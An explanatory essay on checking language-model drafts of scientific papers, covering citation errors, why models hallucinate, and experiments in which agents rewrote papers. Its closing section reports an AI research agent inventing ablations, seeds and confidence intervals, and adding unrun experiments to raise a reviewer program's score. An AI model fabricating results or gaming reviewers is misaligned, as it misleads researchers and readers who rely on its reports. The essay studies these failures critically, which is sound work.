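# Human checking of scientific text drafted by language models: why every sentence needs it and what it costs

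## What it means to check a draft sentence by sentence

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models available to anyone with a browser, and scientists soon began using them to help with writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tracked 379 words that suddenly became common after that release, such as "delves", through 1.2 million open-access papers. It estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of a model's help. In passages of about 255 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Word counts cannot distinguish a paragraph that a model drafted from one that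 it only polished, so the share of papers with model-drafted text is presumably smaller.

To get a draft of an introduction or a related-work section (the part of a paper that describes earlier research), a researcher usually gives the model a set of papers or asks it to find some. For a methods section, the researcher may provide notes and program code, and for a results section, tables and figures. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a computer-science paper, includes a fairly ordinary disclosure that the researchers used language models to draft portions of the text, search the literature and produce first versions of code and derivations, and that they reviewed all of it before use. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers about literature reviews and found that the work runs in a cycle. The model proposes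 papers, and the researcher checks that they fit. The model summarises them, and the researcher compares the summaries with the originals. The model then drafts or refines the text, and the researcher checks again. The interviewees rarely let a model write a related-work section alone.

Sentence-level checking means comparing every claim in every sentence with its evidence. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in the evidence. An author who reads a draft for its overall sense will easily miss one, because generated text reads well whether or not it is true. Authors do this checking because they are as responsible for generated text as for their own writing.

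### Claims and their evidence

A claim is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself, and one sentence may contain several. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains two claims, one about each state. They also show that the claim about California can be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". This splitting has no natural end, so "smallest" can't be taken quite literally. A workable rule is to stop once a checker could settle the whole statement by looking once at a single source, because splitting it further gains nothing.

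A claim can also lose its context when a checker extracts it from a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. A checker who extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations" may then find that he opposes regulation in health care, and mark a true sentence as false. In a scientific paper, the missing context is more likely to be the population or the dataset.

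Evidence is whatever a claim must agree with, such as a cited paper, a data file, a program, a logged result or a proof. The kind of evidence depends on the claim. A checker can confirm what earlier researchers found by reading their paper, but needs the present authors' program and logs to confirm what they did, because the literature doesn't record it.

### Kinds of error

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong citations into nine categories in *How Are Citations Wrong?* and found a published example of each except the catch-all. Many sentences in a draft cite nothing, so checking a whole draft requires broader categories of error, and six are enough.

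- An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe the typical product: real author names, a plausible title and a prestigious venue, all in the correct format.
- An unsupported citation is a citation to a real work that does not contain what the sentence attributes to it. Some are absurd. Liu and colleagues found a sentence about organic materials in electronics with a citation to a study of moth pheromones. The ones that stay on topic are more dangerous. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a test of checking software, the researchers planted a sentence about robust loss functions (training objectives that tolerate wrongly labelled data) and cited a paper on loss correction, which is a different remedy for the same trouble.
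- A wrong concept is one idea in the place of a neighbouring one. Liu and colleagues reproduce a sentence that cites a paper for a "recommended" number of focus groups. The cited researchers had only counted the focus groups in 220 published studies. They later went through 205 articles that referred to their work, and in about half of them found this same switch from description to advice.
- A wrong technical detail is a misstated tool, setting or step, for instance ChatGPT where the researchers in fact used DeepSeek.
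- A wrong number can concern the authors' own work as easily as someone else's. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, found a robotics paper with 500 optimisation steps in the main text and 1,000 in its table, and another paper that overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.
- An overclaim is a statement stronger or wider than its evidence allows. The planted errors in *ScientistCrew* include a mechanism that nobody had measured, described as confirmed, and a result from one dataset extended to two.

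The kinds have no sharp boundaries. When the two annotators working with Liu relabelled 49 of each other's citations, their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact label matters little to an author correcting a draft.

Searching for a reference can show that the cited work doesn't exist, but not whether a real work supports the claim. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. Of the responses from the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% named a work that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. They did not test whether the real papers supported the passages. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested for support in answers to open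 biomedical questions from three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). Among 4,649 citations to papers that existed, the paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. These figures are uncertain because language models did the judging, and a second judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%. Even so, by the first judge's count, more than half of the citations that would pass an existence check needed correction.

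### One sentence, four claims

The procedure has five steps. The checker splits the sentence into claims, finds the evidence for each, compares wording and scope, then accepts, corrects or deletes, and checks again after later edits. Take a made-up sentence, with a made-up source, from the methods section of a psychology paper:

> Following Okafor and Lind (2019), we excluded trials with reaction times more than three standard deviations from the group mean, which removed 212 of 9,600 trials, and fitted a linear mixed model with a random intercept for each participant.

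A trial here is one button press in response to one signal, and the standard deviation measures how widely the times spread. The model at the end is statistical, and its random intercept allows for some people being slower than others throughout.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team excluded trials more than three standard deviations from the group mean | The team's analysis program | Correct |
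| Okafor and Lind used the same rule | Their methods section | Wrong: they measured from each participant's own mean |
| The exclusion removed 212 of 9,600 trials | The log of the analysis | Correct |
| The team fitted a linear mixed model with a random intercept for each participant | The team's analysis program | Correct |

(A purist could split the third claim in two, but one line of the log settles both numbers.)

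The error is in the word "following". A reader who checks only that the reference exists will find a real 2019 paper by Okafor and Lind about cleaning reaction-time data, and a search for "three standard deviations" will find a match in it. A colleague who compares the sentence with the program will also pass it, because the program does what the sentence describes. To find the error, someone has to compare the sentence with the cited methods section and check which mean the three standard deviations are measured from. This matters because measuring from the group mean can exclude many of a generally slow participant's ordinary trials while keeping a fast participant's lapses of attention.

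Many readers do not check whether a cited work exists. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, which received 94 valid answers, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

To correct the sentence, the checker first has to know what the team intended. If they wanted the group mean, the text needs to change, perhaps to "adapting the rule of Okafor and Lind, who used each participant's own mean". If they meant to follow the earlier paper, the mistake is in the program, the team must run the analysis again, and the 212 in the third claim, which had been correct, is out of date. If Okafor and Lind had written nothing about excluding trials, the citation would have to go.

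Checkers can differ in how strictly they compare a sentence with its source. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the annotators counted "300 more annotations" as an error because the true difference was 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models in the study, worked out the 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. The annotators were more lenient in another case, where they accepted "user questions" in a description of a dataset because the source mentioned a classifier of user intents, which implies user questions. Careful people could disagree about both cases, so a checker mainly needs to settle on one standard before starting to keep the verdicts consistent throughout the draft.

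The recheck is easy to forget. The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed said that when a model rewrites a passage, the meaning can shift slightly and citations can end up attached to a different phrase. They also had no lasting record of which passages they had verified. A model asked to shorten the repaired sentence above may well change "adapting the rule of" to "following".

### How often people misreport their sources

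People made these errors long before language models did, and the best figures come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which checkers compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources. In this literature, a quotation is a claim that rests on a cited source, with or without quotation marks, and a quotation error is an error of content, not a misspelled name or a wrong page number.

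An estimated 16.9% of quotations, or about one in six, were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. Minor errors made up 7.8%; one paper, for example, had "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes citations of a review article where the original study should have been cited, which many checkers count as errors even if the statement is true. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so hardly any of them can come from a chatbot, and the error rate did not improve over that period.

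*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher error rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference from the new estimate comes from how quotations were counted. Papers cite the same reference 1.56 times on average, and 22 of the 46 studies in the new estimate reported only the number of references. Baethge and Jergas scaled up the denominators of those studies to account for repeat citations. When they did the same for the 28 studies behind the old estimate, it fell to 17.0%. Results also vary widely between studies, and a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so one in six is a fair summary of medicine as a whole but a poor guide to any single journal.

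Evidence from other fields is thinner. Grove's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* reports on a check of 500 citations that took two months. Information for Practice's *‘Lazy’ authors?* (2025), a digest of a news story in *Science*, also gives a figure of one in six, for the natural and life sciences, but that figure counts papers that mischaracterise a cited finding, not quotations. The two figures do not confirm each other, because if one quotation in six were wrong, nearly every paper with thirty quotations would contain an error.

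Misreported real sources are far more common in print than invented ones. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a news report on a 2026 audit, 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The number is rising fast, but an author who checks only for invented references will miss the more common error.

For errors outside citations, the closest thing to a baseline is the audit by Bianchi and colleagues. They used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in the formulas, tables, calculations and text of 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues. It flagged 4.66 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flags themselves and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Adjusting for false flags and missed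 errors gives roughly 6.5 real mistakes per paper, if planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. Most were minor. Some of the later papers may have been written with a model's help, which makes them a less reliable baseline, but the 2018 papers from the ICLR conference, written years before ChatGPT, already averaged 4.1 flags each.

Comparing these numbers with error rates for generated text takes care. The 16.9% is a share of quotations, so its closest counterpart is the share of unsupported citations in a generated draft. The 15.9% of wrong papers in *OpenBioRQ* is about twice the 8.0% of major errors in medicine, but the two figures are not directly comparable. People judged the medical set, while a language model judged the other, and the medical set came from published articles that authors, reviewers and editors had already gone over. A fair comparison would need human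 first drafts. Bianchi and colleagues counted the mistakes in each paper but not the claims, so their count can't give an error rate per sentence. It is comparable only with another run of the same checker on papers of similar length.

Automated citation counts can also include errors made by the checking software. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers did not lead to any source. If software drops a space from an identifier when it extracts references from a PDF, the identifier looks just like an invented one.

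The error rate depends on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven models in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. In the same study, about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. These results are compatible. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements will be fully supported only 17% of the time.

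## Why the errors arise: agents asked to rewrite 51 published papers

Some errors in a generated draft come from how developers train and test language models, which an author cannot control. Others depend on the material the model worked from. An author can change that material, and an experiment in which software rebuilt 51 published papers gives an idea of how much difference this makes.

### Likely text and true text

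In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. A prediction is good if it matches what people tend to write. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains to biologists that a model therefore produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Suppose a draft has reached the words "we trained the network with a learning rate of". (The learning rate controls how large a correction the network makes at each step.) Thousands of papers continue with one of a few familiar values. Any of these is a good prediction, but at most one is the value this team used.

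Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. It also appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version they later published in *Nature*.

Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Now make up a pile in which half the statements come from the training text and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can sort this pile by a simple rule: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Call the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly m, and the share of false statements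 in the model's own output e. Then

> e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's rate of false statements is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes, minus two terms that are usually small. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

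The factor of two comes from how the pile is made up. A false statement that passes the test has a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least that much to e, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile. Valid statements that fail the test are linked to e less directly. If they are common in the training text, a calibrated model must give a similar total probability to statements below the pass mark. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must go to false statements.

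Suppose, as a test case, that a model never saw a certain person's birthday in training and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the pass mark is 1/364 and no date reaches it. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which fills half the pile, so m is 1/2. Since nothing passes, δ is 0. By the inequality, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess at a birthday is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

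A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would be very bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays (its δ would be 1), so pretraining discourages this behavior.

For facts like these, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derived a more concrete rule by extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of one-off observations in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

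Scientific papers are full of details that probably appear in only one place, such as the number of trials a team excluded or the settings of an instrument. A publication, however, usually appears many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so by the once-only rule models should do well on references. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong, and no correct year. They acknowledge the puzzle and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, but they did not test this.

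Newer models have far more knowledge, but it still seems to depend on how often something appeared in their training text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the writer of a text without web search. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and on under 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. These ratings are a proxy for exposure, because outsiders can't inspect the training text. The test also measured recognition of a writer's style, which differs from recalling a fact such as a sample size.

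### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give helpful and accurate answers, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because of the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank answer.

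Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer many questions and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, because accuracy counts only correct answers.

As a simple precaution, the researchers then had four models answer every question twice and kept an answer only if the two versions agreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Both also fell with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution for all four models.

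Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a correct one gains 1. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9. (For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t).) With either of these penalties in the question, and without the two-answer precaution, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Stating the penalty was therefore not enough to stop the guessing.

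This part of the explanation is weaker than the mathematics. The trial shows which version of a model would score higher under each scoring rule, but the researchers did not train any model under two rules, so it does not show that different tests would have produced more cautious models. Still, the incentive to guess applies easily to a draft, because a plausible learning rate makes a methods section look finished when a blank would not.

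### Findings that widen in the summary

Guessing explains errors about facts a model lacks, but models also make errors about a text they have just been given in full. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: a finding about the participants extended to a whole category of people, a past-tense result put into the present tense, and a description turned into a recommendation.

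One abstract concluded that an operation to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, the operation "is a safe and effective treatment option". The main change is the added claim that the operation is effective. An author who copied the summary into an introduction would be overclaiming while citing a real and relevant paper.

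Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had at least one broad conclusion of this sort. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

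An instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the later training is responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to careful ones. That would fit their finding that newer models mostly did worse than older ones, but it remains a guess. They also count a summary in the present tense as broader even where the evidence would justify it, so these figures are not rates of false statements. The models date from March 2025 or earlier.

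### Errors between one agent and the next

Many systems divide research and writing among several agents, which are language models that each have a set task and access to tools such as web search or a file system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems that search the web and write reports with citations. These reports are not scientific papers, but a system that drafts a related-work section would go through much the same steps.

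In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. Hirsch and colleagues compared sampled sentences from each agent with that agent's own input, so they did not count an earlier mistake against an agent that faithfully repeated it. They counted hallucinations and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

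Agents made few mistakes when they handled one source at a time. Of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages, 3.8% had lost necessary context, and in another system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had a mistake. When AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages for a query together, 62.0% of the sentences had a mistake, as did 70.8% of those in the researcher agent's notes. Most of the mistakes in the notes were hallucinations.

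The orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports trace to it. That share is high partly because the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent with a mistake. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a note that was already false, the method attributes both errors to it. In other cases, the searcher made up a claim and both later agents passed it on accurately. The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. A typical one attached a precise statistic to a source that does not contain it.

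Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%. This gain is promising but only tentative, because it was measured on 50 queries and is not much larger than the standard errors of about 4 points. A language model did the judging, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

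### Papers rebuilt from a 463-word overview

None of these studies counts the errors in a complete scientific paper, which requires knowing what the paper should have contained. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents rewrite 51 published papers from recent conferences in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and multimedia. Of the 51 papers, 32 proposed a method, 12 introduced a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), and 7 did both.

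The writers were coding agents, programs that let a language model read and edit files and run commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's and Codex is OpenAI's. For each paper the agent received

- an overview of the motivation, method and main results, 463 words long on average, which GPT-5 wrote and the researchers checked
- the original figures and tables, with simplified captions
- the original bibliography, with abstracts added
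- the paper's program code, if it was available
- a template with the original section headings.

The instructions required a complete and accurate paper of a set length. They included nothing about leaving a gap where a detail was missing. If the text missed the target length, the agent received a later prompt to expand or shorten it.

GPT-5.4 then split every section except the conclusion into claims and compared them with the original paper. It labelled each claim supported, contradictory or neutral, where neutral meant that the original neither contained the claim nor conflicted with it. A contradiction was major if it involved something like a wrong number, a fabricated result or a wrong account of the method. In a second pass, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 rechecked every contradiction against the original's text and code. The error counts in the table are the major contradictions per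 paper that remained after this pass.

| Agent and model | Methods section | Experiments section | Whole paper | Invented citations | Presentation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 3.86 |
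| Claude Code, team of agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 3.82 |

The methods and experiments sections contain about 80% of the errors for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 73% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Abstracts had at most 0.3 errors per paper. An abstract needs little beyond what the overview contains, but a methods section needs settings, definitions and formulas that don't fit in its 463 words. An author short of time should therefore check the methods first.

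This experiment counts a citation as invented if its key is missing from the bibliography file. The low numbers are unsurprising because the agent has the real bibliography in its folder. They contrast sharply with the results of the test by Topaz and colleagues, where models had to supply references from memory. The count does not measure whether the cited works support the sentences that cite them.

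Miyai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Claude Code presents the research better and Codex makes fewer errors. The presentation score measures how fully a draft covers the key points of the original, so a high-scoring draft may contain more claims that can be wrong. They do not report errors per claim, which would show whether this explains the difference. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the newer model in each family scored higher and made fewer errors than its predecessor.

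### Three errors about one method

The appendix includes two complete drafts of the same paper, with a note beside each major contradiction. The original, by Ota and colleagues (2025), presents PINO, a method that animates groups of people by starting from a model that can animate only pairs and adding one person at a time. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made 13 major errors in its draft, and Codex with GPT-5.4 made 3.

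The Claude draft gives a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 50 rounds of optimisation, where the original has 0.003 and 100. Pretraining encourages plausible numbers like these. But the agent did not have to guess the number of rounds, since the Codex draft gives the correct 100 and attributes it to the released code.

Both drafts misstate how PINO adds a person. Each newcomer interacts with someone already in the scene, called the pivot. In the original paper the pivot can be anyone already there, but both drafts fix it as person 1. Both also contain an identical table caption describing an experiment "using 1 as a pivot", so the caption presumably came with the supplied tables. If so, both agents turned the setting of one experiment into a rule of the method, which is the widening that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries.

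The third error can be detected without outside evidence. PINO steers the animation with several penalties, for instance for bodies that overlap or people who leave their assigned area. According to the Claude draft, each penalty improves its own measure "without significantly degrading others". But the table this sentence discusses shows violations of the assigned area rising from 0.500 to 0.917 when the first penalty is added. The Codex draft reports the rise correctly.

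At least one of the 13 flags is debatable. The Claude draft calls an earlier method, InterControl, "zero-shot", meaning it works without training on the task at hand. The note lists this as an error because Ota and colleagues describe the method differently, but the InterControl paper has "zero-shot" in its title. Statements about other people's work should be checked against the cited paper, and this check used the citing one.

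### What a longer overview changes

Miyai and colleagues repeated the task on 12 of the papers with longer overviews, which averaged 1,492 words instead of 463 and described the method and experiments in more detail. Major errors fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper with Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 with Sonnet 4. Presentation scores also rose.

This is the best evidence here on what causes the errors, because the researchers changed the overview while keeping the model and the papers the same. Adding the details to the overview removed about three quarters of Sonnet 4.6's errors, so the agent probably made most of them by filling gaps with something plausible. It removed only a third of Sonnet 4's errors, which suggests that the older model also made poorer use of the information it had. The sample was only twelve papers, and the researchers did not try the longer overview with Codex.

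Authors should write the settings, exclusions and definitions into their notes before asking for a methods section. A folder of code is a poor substitute, as the 50 rounds of optimisation show. Even with the longer overview, 2.3 major errors per paper remained, and nothing in the draft marks them.

### Errors the counts leave out

The researchers checked 97 of the flagged errors by hand and confirmed 96% of them. They did not search the drafts for errors the software had missed, because they considered that too laborious, so the true totals are probably higher. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues used on published papers found 60% of planted errors. If the software in this study also found only 60% of errors, Sonnet 4.6 would have made about 17 major errors per paper and GPT-5.4 about 5.

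The software may have missed more of one agent's errors than the other's. GPT-5.4 made the first pass over all the drafts, including its own, and a model could easily overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. The hand check can't rule this out, because it covered only errors that the software had flagged.

Neutral claims are a larger gap. An agent can add a detail, or even an experiment that nobody ran, without changing the count of contradictions, as long as the addition sounds reasonable and nothing in the original conflicts with it. The Claude draft about PINO has a section on running times, which gives 90 seconds for a pair and roughly 6 minutes for a group of five on a particular graphics card. No note marks it as a contradiction, which could mean that the original has the same times or that it has none. The team that did the work could tell at once whether the times are real, but everyone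 else would have to look for the log.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in early 2026 and have successors by now. Going by the table, a newer model should do better, but how much better is hard to predict, since errors fell by 71% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and by 13% from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6.

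## Experiments described but never run: the Jr. AI Scientist review

When a draft describes a plausible experiment, only the records of the work can show whether anyone ran it. The University of Tokyo group that had agents rebuild published papers had used such records before, in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025). The report describes an AI research agent, a system built on language models that runs experiments and writes them up. The group compared the agent's unedited drafts with its code and result files.

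Like a new student in a laboratory, Jr. AI Scientist starts from one published paper, with its source text and code, and tries to improve on it. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes an idea. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, turns the idea into a program and revises it until the results beat those of the original, for up to 50 rounds. The system then runs ablations, which test how much a component of the method contributes by removing or changing it.

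Claude Code also writes the paper. It starts with the methods section, which it bases on the code, and takes the results from summary files. It then revises the draft in three rounds, each time comparing it with the code and results and responding to comments from GPT-4o-based reviewer programs.

The researchers tried the system on three papers. Two of these, LoCoOp and GL-MCM, come from members of the same group and cover recognising images that belong to none of the classes a program knows. The third, Min-K%++, presents a method for telling whether a language model was trained on a given text. The system wrote six drafts for each paper, and a researcher who knew the original well picked the best one. The faults described below come from these selected drafts.

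### Citations chosen from abstracts

Every work cited in the three drafts exists. During development the agent sometimes added false entries to the bibliography, and the researchers stopped this by making it fetch every new reference from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. But the references are not always relevant. The LoCoOp draft cites two papers for "virtual outlier synthesis", a way of making artificial outliers for training. One introduced the technique, and the other is a statistics paper about estimating quantiles.

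References the agent reused from the original paper were mostly fine, because it could see how the human authors had used them. For new references, it had only the abstract and its own summary of the abstract. Miyai and colleagues think this is too little to place a citation correctly. That seems right, because an abstract shows what a paper is about but often not which of its statements another author could rely on.

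Some of the wrong citations are close to the right ones. The Min-K%++ draft credits Pythia, a family of language models, to a different paper by the same first author. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), which presents a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, includes a critical review of one of that system's drafts. The draft used an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, but cited a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. The textbook explains LSTMs, so a checker who asks only whether the source supports the sentence might let this pass. Many of the medical studies of quotation errors would have counted it as an error.

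The human check also missed some errors. The LoCoOp draft cites a 2023 paper on contrastive learning as the source of ImageNet, the image collection used in its experiments, although ImageNet's own paper is in the reference list. The researchers wrote their findings in the margins of the drafts but did not mention this error.

### A step in the title that the program skipped

The Min-K%++ draft has "Multi-Scale" in its title. The method scores each word of a text, and according to the draft, the multi-scale step compares that score with three running averages and gives more weight to words that stand out. The draft includes a formula for this step and a value for each of the three settings. The program includes the step as an option, but the run that produced the results did not use it.

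Miyai and colleagues list this under ambiguous method descriptions, which understates the problem. They blame the many rounds of improvement, which left the program full of code from earlier attempts. A colleague who compared the methods section with the program would find the matching code and might well approve the sentence. To catch the error, they would have to check the settings of the particular run.

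Other descriptions are incomplete or wrong. The LoCoOp draft never properly explains how the method calculates the weights that mark parts of an image as background. It also reports 16 training images per class when the experiment used one, and omits that the experiment used only a subset of the data. Sixteen is common in this line of research, so the number looks normal.

The reviewers in *The AI Scientist-v2* found a similar ambiguity. The text read as if a training penalty applied to the LSTM's internal state, and they learned only from the code that it applied to the network's input.

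### Figures without the comparison

The drafts also describe things that their figures do not show. An appendix to the LoCoOp draft concludes that softmax is better than sigmoid for weighting parts of an image, but the figure shows only softmax. The next figure is supposed to compare a trained component with a frozen one but shows only the trained one. The Min-K%++ draft describes "dramatic" changes in a pair of histograms, but according to the margin note, the difference is small and hard to see.

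An attentive reader can catch these overclaims without any files, since the sentence and the figure are both in the paper. The same is true of an error in the Sakana draft, where one version of a network was described in the text as equal to another although the figure showed one performing much better.

### One run reported as three

According to the LoCoOp draft, each experiment used three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices, so repeating an experiment with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. An appendix reports statistical tests with p below 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval for the improvement on each of four test datasets. But the experiment ran only once, so the tests and intervals were made up.

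The invented intervals are consistent with the results table. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the table shows an improvement of 2.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 3.1. The other three intervals also contain the corresponding improvements, so a reader who recalculates everything from the paper will find nothing wrong.

The draft also mentions a test that never took place, using GL-MCM as an alternative way of scoring images. The draft that extends GL-MCM likewise describes an experiment that was never run. The main results, which people check first, were real, but Miyai and colleagues point out that the invented experiments appear in the ablations and side analyses.

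One ablation in the LoCoOp draft was run, but with a different design from the one described. The method puts a heavy weight on learning backgrounds early in training and reduces it later. The draft reports that AUROC falls from 93.0% to 92.1% when the weight stays fixed. (AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is guessing.) The program had actually reversed the schedule, starting low and ending high. The 92.1% is a real result for that reversed schedule, but it does not show the effect of a fixed weight.

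### How a request for ablations produced them

During development, the researchers saw how some of the invented experiments arose. A reviewer program would comment that a draft lacked thorough ablation studies after the experiments were over, when the writing agent could change only the text. The agent often responded by adding ablations that nobody had run, and the review score went up.

The researchers first tried forbidding the agent to invent results. In the revision instructions, they wrote "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" and told the agent to answer requests for new experiments by explaining that these were outside the scope of the study. The agent still tended to invent results when it had too little information about the real ones. Other instructions may have worked against the ban. In the prompt for generating feedback, the researchers asked for more compelling wording instead of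 warnings about overstated claims, and in the general writing guide they forbade a limitations section. They did not test whether these instructions made a difference.

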